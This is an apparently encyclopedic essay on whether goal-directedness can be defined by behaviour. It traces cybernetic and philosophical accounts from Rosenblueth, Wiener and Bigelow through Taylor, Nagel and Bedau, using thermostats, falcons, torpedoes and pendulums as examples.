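# Can goal-directedness be defined by behaviour? Goals, functions and constraints in the theory of teleology

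## What do teleology, goal and function mean?

Goal-directedness is the property of being directed towards some outcome, whether or not that outcome comes about. Almost everyone would call a falcon chasing a pigeon goal-directed, and many people would say the same of a thermostat that keeps a room at twenty degrees. Hardly anyone would say it of a stone falling down a cliff. Since the 1940s philosophers, biologists and engineers have tried to say what the falcon and the thermostat share and the stone lacks. They disagree about whether it is enough to observe what a system does, or whether one must also know how it works inside, how it came to exist, or who is observing it. Researchers who study AI agents have recently taken up the same question.

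A peregrine chasing prey in level flight turns at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the prey rotates. Engineers call this rule proportional navigation, and *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* points out that it also guides missiles. If the prey swerves, the line of sight rotates and the falcon turns too. A thermostat is cruder. In a common design, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms and switches the heating off, then straightens as the room cools and switches it back on. In both cases, a disturbance that would carry the system away from a certain outcome triggers a response that brings it back, which engineers call negative feedback. The stone has no such response, so if a ledge is in its way, it stops there.

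A falling stone has a predictable end point. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) discussed a critic who had argued from this that a released stone must be "programmed" to fall, just as living things are programmed to do what they do. Mayr replied that a stone that falls in the mountains and kills someone would then count as programmed to kill. He distinguished two meanings of the Greek word *telos*, end point and goal. A rainstorm has an end point, when the rain stops, but no goal. A fertilised egg has a goal, the adult into which it develops. Rivers reaching the sea and hot iron cooling also have end points but no goals, and Mayr held that the question "what for?" is out of place for such processes.

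### The basic terms

The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends or purposes of things, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). The central idea, according to McDonough's *Introduction* to a history of the concept (2020), is that some things happen or exist for the sake of other things. Hippos, for example, lie in mud to cool themselves. Dresow and Love point out in *Teleonomy* (2023) that writers use the word both for a form of explanation and for the phenomenon that seems to call for it. "The falcon turned left in order to catch the pigeon" is a teleological explanation. A definition of goal-directedness has to capture the phenomenon, which here is whatever it is about the falcon that makes this explanation apt.

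A goal is the outcome, or set of outcomes, towards which a system's activity is directed. It may be a place to reach, an event to bring about or a condition to maintain. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) contrasts the homing missile, whose goal is to destroy an external target, with the thermostat, whose goal is to maintain a condition. Calling something a goal does not imply that the system knows or wants anything. For this reason, Mayr preferred "goal-directed", which he considered purely descriptive, to "purposive", since talk of purpose and intention brings in human psychology.

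A function is what a part or trait is for. A heart is for pumping blood, while the throbbing sound it makes is merely something it does. Functions and goals are easy to confuse because a thing with a goal usually has parts with functions. In a thermostat, the metal strip has the function of gauging the temperature, and the thermostat as a whole has the goal of keeping the room warm. But a thing can have a function without having a goal. A coat peg, as Tugby observes, has a function only when people use it in pursuing their own goals. The peg itself is too simple to pursue anything, and if its screws come loose, it does nothing to keep the coat off the floor.

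Something in biology can have a function without having a goal. Okasha (2022) remarks in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are structures, and only activities, processes and the systems that carry them out can have goals. A goal also need not be a function. Tugby reports that many biologists think an organism's overall goal is to survive and perhaps reproduce. If they are right, that goal may contribute to nothing larger, in which case it is not a function of anything.

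The peg also differs from the antlers in where its function comes from. McDonough describes a box that once held shoes and now holds a child's Lego. Its function changed while the box stayed the same, so the function must have come from the people using it. Philosophers call such ends extrinsic. The child who goes to the bedroom to play with the Lego has an intrinsic end, one that nobody imposed from outside. Definitions of goal-directedness differ on whether the thermostat is more like the box or the child.

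### Can a future end explain a present event?

Scientists have long distrusted teleology, in large part because it seems to require later events to cause earlier ones. The falcon turns left and catches the pigeon three seconds later. If the catch explains the turn, and if explaining an event means giving its causes, then the catch would have to act backwards in time. Duke University's *Teleology*, a page introducing research on the subject, describes the same air of magic in the acorn, which seems to be guided by the oak it will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists backward causation among the main reasons biologists distrust teleological language, along with the suspicions that it brings in a special life-force and attributes minds to things that have none.

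The standard answer is that an explanation can name an end that never occurs. Tugby notes that a knife has the function of cutting even if it lies unused in a drawer until it rusts. No future cutting exists to affect anything earlier, yet the knife is still for cutting. McDonough gives a case that involves a goal as well as a function. A child goes into the kitchen to get a cookie, but there are no cookies. "To get a cookie" still seems to explain the trip.

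The argument from these failures also applies to successful cases, where one might still think the future event is a cause. Suppose two falcons fly the same path, but one catches its pigeon and the other narrowly misses at the end. Whatever explains the first bird's left turn should also explain the second's, and the second bird made no later catch that could have caused its turn.

So the cause must be something else that already exists when the falcon turns. Mayr proposed a program, by which he meant coded information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. Such a program is material and exists before the process starts, so the goal, he wrote, "does not lie in the future, but is coded in the program." In a person the cause would be an intention, and in a thermostat it would be the position of the dial. None of these causes has to act backwards in time. This still leaves open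 what makes it true that the falcon was after a pigeon it failed to catch. Tugby concedes that unrealised goals raise hard questions about what goal-directedness is, but denies that they have anything to do with backward causation.

Mid-century biologists also tried to avoid the worry by changing the word. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognise goal-directedness without accepting that ends directly produce their effects, an idea he blamed on Aristotle. Dresow and Love say Aristotle held no such view. Mayr narrowed the term to processes that run on a program. The biologist Jacques Monod applied it to anatomy as well, until it was hard to distinguish from "adapted". The term became less common after the 1970s, partly because philosophers had by then shown that some teleological explanations are respectable. For example,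 an explanation of why hearts exist can cite what earlier hearts did for the animals that had them, so the cause still comes before the effect. Dresow and Love now regard "teleonomy" as little more than a synonym for goal-directedness, with the drawback that nobody agrees what it covers.

### Where the property might lie

The facts that make a system goal-directed might lie in four places.

One way to define goal-directedness is by behaviour, using only a system's actual or possible inputs and outputs and leaving out its inner workings and history. The engineers and philosophers who first compared animals with self-correcting machines started with this kind of definition, and research on AI agents has largely followed them, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) observe in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

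Several very different theories appeal to the system's present organisation, meaning its parts and how they now act on one another. Mayr's account belongs here because he held that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. So does the proposal that a goal-directed system must contain an inner representation of its goal. Others focus on self-maintenance, as when the heart drives the circulation that feeds it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), for example, treats goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining system to preserve, recover or create the conditions that keep it viable, rather than merely as a target that a designer has assigned. A drawback is that an ordinary thermostat, which does not keep itself in existence, has at best a goal borrowed from its designer.

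A third view is that a system's ends depend on its history, either what natural selection favoured in its ancestors or what a designer intended. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama say that most theories that explain meaning through biological norms base those norms on past selection. They would instead base them on how an organism maintains itself today.

The last candidate is the relation between the system and whoever describes it. Kant thought that people cannot help seeing living things as purposive, but that the purpose is only apparent and reflects the limits of human understanding. Okasha takes seriously the related possibility that a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis may have nothing in common except that both remind us of someone aiming at something. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) also makes goal-directedness depend on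 the observer, but for a different reason. It argues that every system with inputs and outputs can be described as if it had a goal, so a further principle must separate the meaningful descriptions from the trivial ones, and the choice of that principle is arbitrary.

Invented examples help to keep the four apart. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard throws together a device that matches a factory thermostat part for part. Under a definition based on behaviour or present organisation, either both devices have a goal or neither does. Under a historical definition, the scrapyard device may have no goal, since nobody designed it and nothing selected it. Suppose also that a sealed box switches the heating at exactly the same moments as the thermostat, whatever the weather, but does so by looking up each sequence of temperatures in a huge stored table. The box behaves like the thermostat but is organised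 differently, so a definition based on organisation can distinguish the two even though one based on behaviour can't. If goal-directedness depends on the observer, the answer in all three cases depends on who is asking and for what purpose.

The view of Daniel McShea and colleagues fits the scheme awkwardly. They hold that a goal-directed thing is directed by a larger field around it, as the light field guides a sunflower turning with the sun. If "organisation" may include a system's surroundings, their view belongs under that heading; otherwise it needs its own.

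### Four tests for a definition

Okasha complains that no theory in the cybernetic tradition, which grew out of the study of self-correcting machines, has managed at once to rule out false cases, pick out the goal a process is directed towards, and allow for goals that are never reached. These three requirements are good tests for any definition of goal-directedness, wherever it locates the property. A fourth test concerns the definition's wording.

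A definition of goal-directedness should exclude a stone, but this requirement is hard to meet and also disputed. It is hard to meet because a marble in a bowl behaves rather like a thermostat, rolling back to the bottom when pushed up the side. As for the dispute, *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), written by field theorists, counts a rock falling in a well as minimally goal-directed. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, challenges the assumption that rocks and water lie outside teleology. Tugby asks why we shouldn't say that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, only less so than a missile. Counting a stone as goal-directed therefore doesn't by itself refute a definition, but the definition then needs a scale that places a falcon far above the stone. Otherwise the term would apply to nearly everything and wouldn't help us tell things apart.

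A definition should also include goals that the system fails to reach. A falcon that catches nothing was still hunting. In harder cases the object of the goal no longer exists, as when a salmon tries to return to the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up.

The definition should also pick out one goal rather than many. The falcon might be after this pigeon, any pigeon, or a meal. Its steering rule is to turn whenever the line of sight to the prey swings and fly straight when it stops swinging, so "keep the prey in a constant direction" describes the flight about as well as "catch the prey" does. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem with a mouse in a maze, which may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Requiring exactly one goal may be too strict. Okasha allows that singling out "the" goal along a chain of causes and effects is probably in part a matter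 of convention. Even so, a definition should count warming the room as a thermostat's goal, but not wearing out its switch, although the thermostat reliably does both.

Finally, the definition should not use the words "goal" or "intention", or phrases that mean the same. "A system is goal-directed if it keeps adjusting until it gets what it is after" is true of the falcon but explains nothing, because "what it is after" means its goal. "Intention" is also too narrow. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that it leaves out machines, and also the tadpole, which grows into a frog without intending to. Not everyone accepts this fourth test. Tugby argues that goal-directedness rests on powers that are themselves directed at ends, and that no description free of ends will capture it. But anyone who wants to define goal-directedness by behaviour must accept the test, because such a definition is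 meant to identify goals from movements without assuming them.

Identifying a single goal is harder if the definition must also cover goals that are missed. A caught pigeon is some evidence of what the falcon was after. When the falcon misses, an observer has only its flight path to go on, and many possible goals would fit that path.

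## Can purpose be defined by feedback?

The best-known attempt to define purpose by behaviour grew out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then wrote a short paper classifying all kinds of behaviour in animals and machines.

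Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying an object by relating its output to its input while deliberately ignoring its structure. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They defined behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that someone could detect from outside. They admitted that this definition covers far too much to be useful, so they narrowed it in steps.

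"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and passive if it doesn't. A thrown ball's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird only uses energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and as random otherwise. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For example, a torpedo reaches such a condition when it touches a hull.

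Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback, a word engineers used in two senses. In positive feedback, which occurs in some amplifiers, part of the output returns as input and adds to the signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it involved negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it happens too fast for the snake to adjust it by watching the frog.

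Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The paper called the cat's pursuit first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only one path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow requires a still higher order of prediction. The paper suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders they can manage.

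The cat's path may not show prediction, because the falcon's steering rule also takes it to a point ahead of the pigeon without any forecast. The falcon predicts if "predictive" describes the path, but if the word describes how the bird produces the path, watching an ordinary chase won't show whether it predicts. The term "feedback" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Torpedoes, clocks and guns

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to favour no outcome. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, since someone can fire it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers itself towards its target, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines intrinsically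 purposeful.

A gunner who sees where a shell lands and adjusts the aim also uses feedback, but the gunner makes the correction, whereas the torpedo corrects its own course. This gives "intrinsic" a clear sense, though not the traditional one, since somebody built the torpedo to hit ships. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects that if "intrinsic" covers torpedoes, it is unclear what would count as an extrinsic purpose. Calling a thing's purpose extrinsic when someone else has to steer it would not answer this objection, which is about whose purpose the steering serves.

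The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already doubted in 1917 that correcting errors is enough for purpose. As Nahas recounts, he saw no reason to say that a thermostat responds *in order to* restore the balance, although its response does restore it. Perry thought we could properly speak of means and ends only when an animal learns, by trying one act after another and adopting the one that works. This test would exclude the torpedo, but it seems too strict, because it would also exclude a newly hatched animal that gets its first meal by instinct.

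Striking evidence that feedback matters to living things came from a disorder of purposeful movement. Suppose a light-seeking machine is 10 degrees off course. If each correction removes half the error, the error shrinks to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine swings to 15 degrees off on the other side, then to 22.5 degrees off on the first side, and keeps swinging wider until it misses the light. Engineers call such feedback undamped. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved similarly, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Patients with this tremor show no obvious disturbance at rest. But when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

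Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed on this basis that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The case helps their project, since it suggests that feedback can have recognisable effects on behaviour. But the hypothesis they drew from it is about the nervous system. The patient also never reaches the final condition, and we know what the movement was for because the doctor asked for it.

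### Who does the interpreting?

The words "may be interpreted" are a problem for a behavioural definition because they make purpose depend on an interpreter, who with a little ingenuity can see almost any process as directed to wherever it ends up. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" anticipates this objection and replies that the purpose of a voluntary act is not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. When we decide to drink, we select a purpose, and the muscles then do what is necessary without separate commands. According to the paper, experimenters who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had failed to reproduce voluntary action because the stimulation set off the output pathways but not a purpose.

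If they were right, a human purpose is a fact about processes inside the body, which their method leaves out. The reply doesn't help with the torpedo either, since a torpedo performs no voluntary acts. They conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

They hoped that feedback would supply the missing precision. But an observer can measure an error only after deciding which state counts as error-free, and their account of teleological behaviour still refers to "the final state interpreted as the purpose". A definition of this kind can describe how a system approaches a goal only after somebody has identified the goal by some other means.

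In a footnote, the philosopher Richard Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) suggests a wording that would avoid the circle. It describes negative feedback, without mentioning goals, as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object and opposing whatever it is doing. But this description arguably also fits a falling stone. The faster the stone falls, the more the air resists it, until its speed stops increasing, and nobody would call that speed the stone's goal.

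### Is feedback a fact about behaviour?

The 1943 paper is also inconsistent about how much purpose depends on feedback. It says, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an object needs signals from the goal at some time to reach it. It then describes a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses: any purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal to start it, but only teleological behaviour needs signals throughout.

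This reading covers the frog, which sees the fly before it strikes. But one look beforehand doesn't correct anything, so it isn't negative feedback as they had just defined it. The reading also doesn't cover another of their examples, a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp although it is insensitive to light. That machine never gets a signal from the lamp, and it is hard to see how it differs from a well-aimed gun, which they had ruled out. The simplest repair is to drop the claim that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback. But then feedback marks out only one kind of purposeful behaviour, and the definition of purpose rests on the phrase "may be interpreted" alone.

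Feedback also seems to be a fact about mechanism, since one explains how a thermostat corrects itself by describing its working parts. Nahas, however, reads the 1943 definition as purely about inputs and outputs that anyone could observe from outside. This reading has some merit, because one can test whether a torpedo uses feedback by moving the target and seeing whether the torpedo turns. One could likewise test a frog by jerking the fly aside mid-strike.

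Rosenblueth and colleagues argued instead that the frog's strike is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. This is a good argument, but it rests on how nerves work. Their division between active and passive behaviour has a similar difficulty, since finding out where an object gets its energy may mean opening it up.

The sealed box controls the heating from a stored table. Its switching changes the room's temperature, which returns to the box as input, so there is a loop through the surroundings, as with a thermostat. But nothing in the box registers how far the room is from twenty degrees. The box therefore has negative feedback if that requires only that the output vary with the error, but not if some part of the device must register the error. No record of inputs and outputs would show that such a part is missing.

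Rosenblueth and his co-authors would probably have accepted the looser meaning. As Nahas notes, two of them wrote in 1945 that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. The looser meaning keeps the definition behavioural, but "feedback" then no longer explains how the thermostat keeps the room warm, because the word applies equally to a device that works in another way. Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that critics had mostly attacked the black-box approach and the word "teleological", while both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition.

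### The exchange with Taylor

Taylor's criticism, a reply and a rejoinder all appeared in one issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950). One of Taylor's smaller points was that a perfectly still object with other things moving around it would "behave" by the 1943 definition, since it changes position relative to its surroundings. A more serious point concerned the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper never defined. Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and almost any outcome stands in some definite relation to something.

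Nahas recounts two cases that Taylor built on this weakness. A roulette wheel would count as purposeful if someone added a weight to it, and so would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on the first of January. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had excluded the clock because it had no final condition, but breaking down gives it one, which coincides with another event. Taylor also asked about goals that are not there, a difficulty for any view on which signals must come from the goal.

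In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their earlier paper to which Taylor did not emphatically object. They did concede the point about the roulette wheel. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful, with the weighted wheel and the compass needle as examples. There is some reason to include the needle, since it swings back to north when knocked. But the falling stone and the marble in a bowl are passive too, and the revision removed the rule that had excluded them.

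The broken clock is a weaker counterexample than the wheel. A weighted wheel tends to stop at the same place however one spins it, whereas the clock stopped at midnight once, by coincidence. But using this difference requires looking beyond the final condition to what the object does on other occasions, which the 1943 definition of a goal didn't include.

Rosenblueth and Wiener held to their main principle that a purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object's structure or speculation about it. They described a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sense organs and controls replaced the driver. Perhaps it would make no difference to the man trying to dodge the car. But their description had already stated the purpose. A driver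 who only wanted to frighten the man might follow the same path until the last few metres.

In the rejoinder, Taylor offered a rival definition, that behaviour is purposeful when it results from an agent's desire for something and a belief, possibly unconscious, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. This excludes the compass and the broken clock, and it excludes Nagel's tadpole unless tadpoles have beliefs about metamorphosis. Taylor also argued that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

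The two positions differ on a weapon that seeks targets its designer never intended. Suppose engineers build a torpedo to sink enemy ships by homing on propeller noise, and after launch it turns round and chases the ship that fired it. On Taylor's definition, only people have purposes here, and the torpedo is frustrating those purposes. For Rosenblueth and Wiener, purpose must be recognisable from the act, so the torpedo's purpose is to reach the ship that launched it. Their view is more convincing here, because the crew can predict the torpedo's course from what it tracks but not from what its designer intended. The torpedo's goal therefore can't simply be the designer's.

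Taylor's point about picking out the goal still holds. The same turns would fit a torpedo pursuing this ship, any ship, or the loudest noise in the water. To start telling these apart, the crew would have to change the circumstances, for instance by towing a noisy decoy, and see which way the torpedo went.

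## Which patterns of behaviour would show a goal?

If a torpedo hits a ship once, the ship may simply have been in its path. But coincidence is hard to believe if torpedoes hit the ship from whichever side a submarine launches them, even when the ship turns or a current pushes them sideways. In the 1940s and 1950s, several biologists and philosophers proposed that goal-directedness consists in this kind of pattern. Tugby traces the idea through E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel. They looked for plasticity, which is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, which is compensating for disturbances to stay on course for the outcome.

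A frog's strike is plastic because the frog can hit a fly from many positions. But if the strike really is too fast to correct, the frog will miss when someone jerks the fly aside mid-strike, so the strike is not persistent. A falcon's pursuit is both plastic and persistent, while Taylor's broken clock, which stopped at midnight by coincidence, is neither.

Russell, a biologist, observed in 1945 that the end state of an organism's activity is more constant than the way the organism reaches it. An animal that fails by one method tries another, and usually stops once it succeeds. Braithwaite was interested in the range of conditions under which the goal comes about. Tugby, following the philosopher Justin Garson, reports that Braithwaite meant different environmental conditions, not just different positions in the same surroundings. A falcon that can catch pigeons only in still air has a narrower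 range than one that can also catch them in a crosswind.

Sommerhoff tried to say exactly how behaviour and circumstances must fit together. Suppose a pigeon chased by a falcon starts to swerve left. The start of the swerve affects where the pigeon will be a second later and, because the falcon sees it, how the falcon turns. If the pigeon had swerved right, the falcon would have turned differently and still met it. But if the pigeon had gone right and the falcon left, the falcon would have missed. Sommerhoff called this relation *directive correlation*. The falcon's turn and the pigeon's later position are directively correlated, with respect to the catch, because both vary with the same earlier event and only the matching pairs lead to a catch. The last condition is needed because if every pair led to a catch, the falcon's turning would make no difference.

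One advantage of these definitions is that an observer can apply them without looking inside the system. As Tugby describes it, the observer guesses at a goal, puts the system in different situations, and sees whether its behaviour changes in the way needed to reach that goal. The definitions also avoid a circularity. Many philosophers hold that a part's function is its contribution to some goal of the whole system, which would be circular if identifying the goal required knowing the functions of the parts.

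Mayr held that a goal-directed process is one that runs on a program. Nagel objected that nobody can see the program in an organism, yet people reliably judge which of its activities have goals, and this gave him another reason to start from behaviour. Okasha finds the objection unconvincing because it confuses how we recognise a thing with what the thing is. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of. Plasticity and persistence may likewise be excellent evidence of a goal without being what makes something goal-directed.

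### Nagel's definition

Nagel's definition, as Tugby sets it out, concerns a system S, its environment E, and a state G that S is in or could get into. S has parts A, B, C and so on, which affect whether it is in G. The variables A<sub>x</sub>, B<sub>y</sub> and C<sub>z</sub> describe the states of these parts, and F<sub>w</sub> describes the environment. When S is in G, a *primary variation* is a change in one of these variables that would take S out of G if the others stayed the same. S is "directively organized" with respect to G if its parts change in ways that keep S in G, or move it back towards G, when a primary variation within some range occurs. Nagel also required G to be distinctive of the system rather than a state it merely happens to be in.

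In the example of a heated room, let G be any room temperature from 19 to 21 °C, and suppose that the room settles at the outdoor temperature plus 10 degrees for every kilowatt of heating. A thermostat can set the heater to any power up to 3 kW. When it is 5 °C outside, 1.5 kW keeps the room at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature fell to 4.5 °C, the room would settle at 19.5 °C with the heater still at 1.5 kW, which is still in G, so this fall is not a primary variation. A fall to −5 °C is a primary variation, because at 1.5 kW the room would cool to 10 °C. The thermostat compensates by raising the power to 2.5 kW, which brings the room back to 20 °C.

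At full power the 3 kW heater adds 30 degrees, so it can keep the room at 19 °C or above when the outdoor temperature is at least −11 °C. With the heater off, the room is as warm as the air outside, so G fails when that air is above 21 °C. The heater can therefore maintain G for outdoor temperatures from −11 to 21 °C. A 6 kW heater adds up to 60 degrees, which extends the range to −41 to 21 °C. The upper limit stays the same because no heater can cool a room.

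Nagel, Braithwaite, and Rosenblueth and Wiener all accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. For Nagel, one system is more directively organised than another if it can compensate for a more inclusive range of primary variations. The room with the 6 kW heater is therefore more goal-directed than the room with the 3 kW heater, since it can also cope with colder weather. A heater fixed at 1.5 kW holds G when it is 4 to 6 °C outside, but it compensates for nothing, so its degree of goal-directedness is zero. In a town where it never gets colder than −11 °C, the two thermostatic heaters would always do the same thing and would differ only in what they would do if it got colder. A behavioural definition can include this difference because it covers possible outputs as well as actual ones.

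But many systems cannot be ranked this way. A cooler that can take up to 30 degrees off the room's temperature would hold G at outside temperatures from 19 to 51 °C. Neither this range nor the 3 kW heater's contains the other, so neither machine counts as more goal-directed. It is even less clear how to compare a thermostat with a falcon, which has to cope with crosswinds and swerving pigeons.

The definition also leaves it unclear which G to choose. Suppose the 3 kW heater's thermostat is still set to 20 °C, but G is any room temperature from 0 to 40 °C. The room now stays in G when it is between −30 and 40 °C outside, a span of 70 degrees instead of 32. Of those 70 degrees, 40 need no compensation, because the room can drift that far within G with the heater's power unchanged. The thermostat compensates for the remaining 30. The same subtraction for the original G, 32 minus 2, also leaves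 30. By Nagel's measure, the thermostat is therefore as strongly directed towards the wide range as towards the narrow one. The narrow range is the better description, since the room is close to 20 °C on most days. Nagel's requirement that G be distinctive of the system may be meant to capture this, but it leaves open how distinctive a state must be.

### Marbles and pendulums

A marble in a bowl also seems to fit the definition. Its behaviour is plastic because it rolls back to the bottom from any side, and persistent because it still gets there if nudged on the way, unless the nudge sends it over the rim. A pendulum in a gust of wind likewise returns to its lowest point through smaller and smaller swings. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases "the equilibrium problem". Nagel conceded that without a further condition the term "goal-directed"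 would apply to "well nigh all processes", and would then be useless for telling them apart.

Excluding everything that returns to an equilibrium would rule out too much. Nagel's favourite biological example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water from the blood, and when it sweats, its muscles release more water into it. This is also an equilibrium, but nearly everyone in the debate regards it as a clear case of goal-directedness. It is difficult to say what the kidneys and muscles have that the bowl lacks.

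Nagel answered, borrowing from Sommerhoff, that a goal-directed system must have "orthogonal", or independent, variables. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Okasha calls this "somewhat obscure", but Nagel's example, the Watt governor, makes it clearer. The governor regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

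If someone uncouples the governor from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. The two vary together only because an engineer has joined them, not because a law of nature connects them. The marble's position can't be uncoupled from the force on it in this way, because gravity and the slope determine how hard the marble is pushed back at each point on the side of the bowl. Nagel therefore counts the governor and its engine as goal-directed, but not the marble in its bowl.

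The governor is a less tidy example than philosophers have usually assumed. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that it does not hold an engine at a constant speed, since the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. This is unavoidable because the arms respond to the speed and also set the valve, so the valve can stay further open only if the engine runs slower. G must then be a range of speeds. Weinberger also argues that it is more illuminating to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to the engine's changing workload. If so, even this standard example of a goal-directed machine fits two descriptions of its goal.

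### Which variables must be independent?

Bedau mainly objects that Nagel never made clear which variables have to be independent, and that no way of specifying them gives the right results. If any two variables affecting the system would do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band would count as goal-directed, because the band's length depends on the air temperature, which cannot be worked out from gravity. Most real pendulums would count too, since things like air resistance also affect them.

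One might require a goal-directed system to have two independent restoring forces. This would include the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles both help to restore the water level, and exclude the ordinary pendulum, because the temperature does nothing to bring it back. But it would also include a pendulum Bedau imagines, which has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to its lowest point, and adding a magnet surely doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but also the blood system. The kidneys and muscles each respond to the amount of water in the blood, and Bedau says they are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with the magnet.

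Goal-directedness cannot require the disturbance to be independent of the response that counters it, because the better a system works, the more closely its responses match the disturbances. In the heated room, every extra degree of cold outside brings another 0.1 kW of heating. Nagel revised his condition to allow for this, in reply to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Disturbance and response must be independent *apart from* whatever balance the system itself brings about. The uncoupled governor illustrates the revised condition, because taking the system apart removes the balance.

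Bedau replies that one can take a bowl apart too. If someone smashes it or slices off its sides, the marble no longer returns when pushed. The balance in the intact bowl therefore depended on how the system was put together as well as on the laws of nature, so the marble passes Nagel's revised test. Bedau adds that requiring a complicated connection between disturbance and response doesn't help. He imagines a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum and has an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, while the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of its rubber band. The connection is now very complicated, but the pendulum still has no goal.

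These objections show that Nagel's wording fails, but uncoupling a governor still seems different from smashing a bowl. The uncoupled governor still has working arms and a working valve, and an engineer could reconnect them the other way round, so that the valve opened wider as the engine sped up. The bowl doesn't have one part that responds to the marble's position and another that pushes the marble back, and the pendulum with the magnet doesn't have separate parts for these jobs either. A condition that required such parts might exclude all of Bedau's pendulums while admitting the governor, the thermostat and the kidneys.

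Such a condition would no longer be behavioural. Suppose a camera and a computer steered a small motorised ball around a flat dish so that it copied a marble's every movement. The steered ball could have a goal although the marble does not. According to Tugby, Garson says that defenders of the theory took a "mechanistic" turn to exclude balls and pendulums. They looked inside, where a ball is the same all the way through but a typical goal-directed system has distinct parts that work together. Montévil (2017), in *Philosophical accounts of biological functions*, reports that Garson classes Sommerhoff and Braithwaite as behaviourists but Nagel as a mechanist, and that critics have severely criticised both camps.

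Tugby suggests that requiring negative feedback and Nagel's independence condition complement each other, and he takes it as clear that marbles and pendulums have no negative feedback. Weinberger says that even a simple pendulum has it, in the sense that displacing the pendulum produces an opposing force. The disagreement comes from the same ambiguity as in the sealed-box case. The requirement excludes the pendulum only if it means that some part must register the error, and whether a part does so is again a fact about parts rather than behaviour.

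Bedau instead concludes from the failure of these conditions that pendulums and marbles lack goals because their behaviour benefits nothing. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and an engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine. As a test, he imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble moves just as before, but now its movements benefit the animal, and the organ belongs to a goal-directed system.

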